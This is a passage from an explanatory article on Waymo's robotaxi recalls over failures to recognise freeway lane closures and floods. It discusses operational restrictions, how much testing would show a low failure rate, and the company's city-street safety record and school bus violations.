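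The June recall covered only the fifth-generation system, and InsideEVs expected the newer sixth-generation cars not to have the problem. The November recalls include both generations. Waymo evidently could not rule out the fault even in cars with new hardware and a later version of the software.

### Boundaries that someone can check from outside the car

In its two withdrawals, Waymo kept its cars off freeways. That rule is easy to enforce because the company's map shows which roads are freeways, and the software can plan a route without them before the car sets off. Waymo's attempts to return relied on a different rule, that cars could use freeways but had to stay out of closed lanes. Every driver follows this rule, but a car can obey it only by recognising signs and cones, the ability that had failed.

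| Boundary | What it takes to enforce it | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No freeways | A road map and the car's position | The map is wrong |
| No freeways with a planned closure | An up-to-date list of closures | The crew starts early, moves the cones or closes a lane in an emergency |
| No driving when floods are likely | Weather forecasts | One road floods in light rain |
| No closed lanes | A car that recognises the closure and gives it priority | The car misses it, or puts another hazard first |

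A list of planned closures is a useful compromise, and Waymo has worked on this. It should have helped in Phoenix, where the construction zones were planned in advance, but it can't cover a lane that police close after a crash or cones that a crew sets out a kilometre early.

Waymo took a similar approach in an earlier recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. While it developed a full remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, every affected car had these changes by 20 April. A forecast is a crude guide to whether a particular road is flooded, but limits based on it don't depend on how the car reacts to the water.

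Banning freeways is a crude boundary because it also excludes the trips on which nothing would have gone wrong, surely the great majority. It makes passengers' journeys slower and moves some of the risk to city streets, which have more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, and where human drivers generally have more crashes per mile. The ban is still reasonable while the fault remains, because the people most at risk are road workers standing in a lane they believe is closed. They never agreed to take part, and they can't watch every approaching car.

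### How much evidence a return would need

The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports that this means proving the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Neither condition includes a numerical threshold, but we can estimate how much testing it would take to show that one had been met.

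Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo's fleet passes 10,000 freeway closures a month and enters one in every 1,000. That would produce ten entries a month, slightly above the actual rate of eleven in the 40 days to 9 November. A test of 100 closures would probably produce no entries. If a system passes n closures in a row without an entry, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Waymo would therefore need about 3,000 passes without an entry to show that the rate was below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it was below one in 10,000. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean one entry a month.

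The kinds of closures matter as well as the number. The Phoenix cars passed signs at a ramp, the Bay Area cars drove between cones beside an open lane, and the car on Interstate 280 encountered a moving police block with no cones. Thousands of passes through coned-off lanes without error would reveal little about how a car would handle a police block.

Waymo can gather some of this evidence without relying on the software alone for safety, since it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A specialist who knows that the software handles closures badly, and is watching for them, is a much better fallback than a car owner who has never heard of the problem. The company can also count near misses, in which the specialist had to intervene. These will be more common than entries into closures, and so more informative.

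### The record on city streets

Waymo's record is strongest where it still operates. The company reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury, according to Potter. These are the company's own figures, and the comparison depends on matching the roads and conditions fairly. But even if the human crash rate used in the comparison were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

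Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways, so it supports the restricted service that remained after November but not the freeway service that stopped. Splitting the record by type of road allowed the DMV to stop the part with a known fault and leave the rest running. A regulator who looked at one overall safety figure might have let the freeway trips continue because the total was good, or shut down the whole service because of the construction zones. Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month by January 2026, so the part that continued is substantial.

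Crash figures also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. They would include none of the entries into closed lanes, nor the cases where a car passes a stopped school bus, which is still an unsolved problem on the streets. According to Claims Journal, Waymo issued an update for the school bus problem late in 2025, but most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether it had failed. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are separately investigating a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

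Keeping Waymo's cars away from school buses is harder than keeping them off freeways, because buses stop on ordinary streets and road maps don't show where they will stop. Waymo could use bus timetables to keep its cars off school routes at the start and end of the school day, but this would close many residential streets to its service twice a day. Without such a restriction, the safety of children crossing the road depends on the car recognising the bus and stopping.
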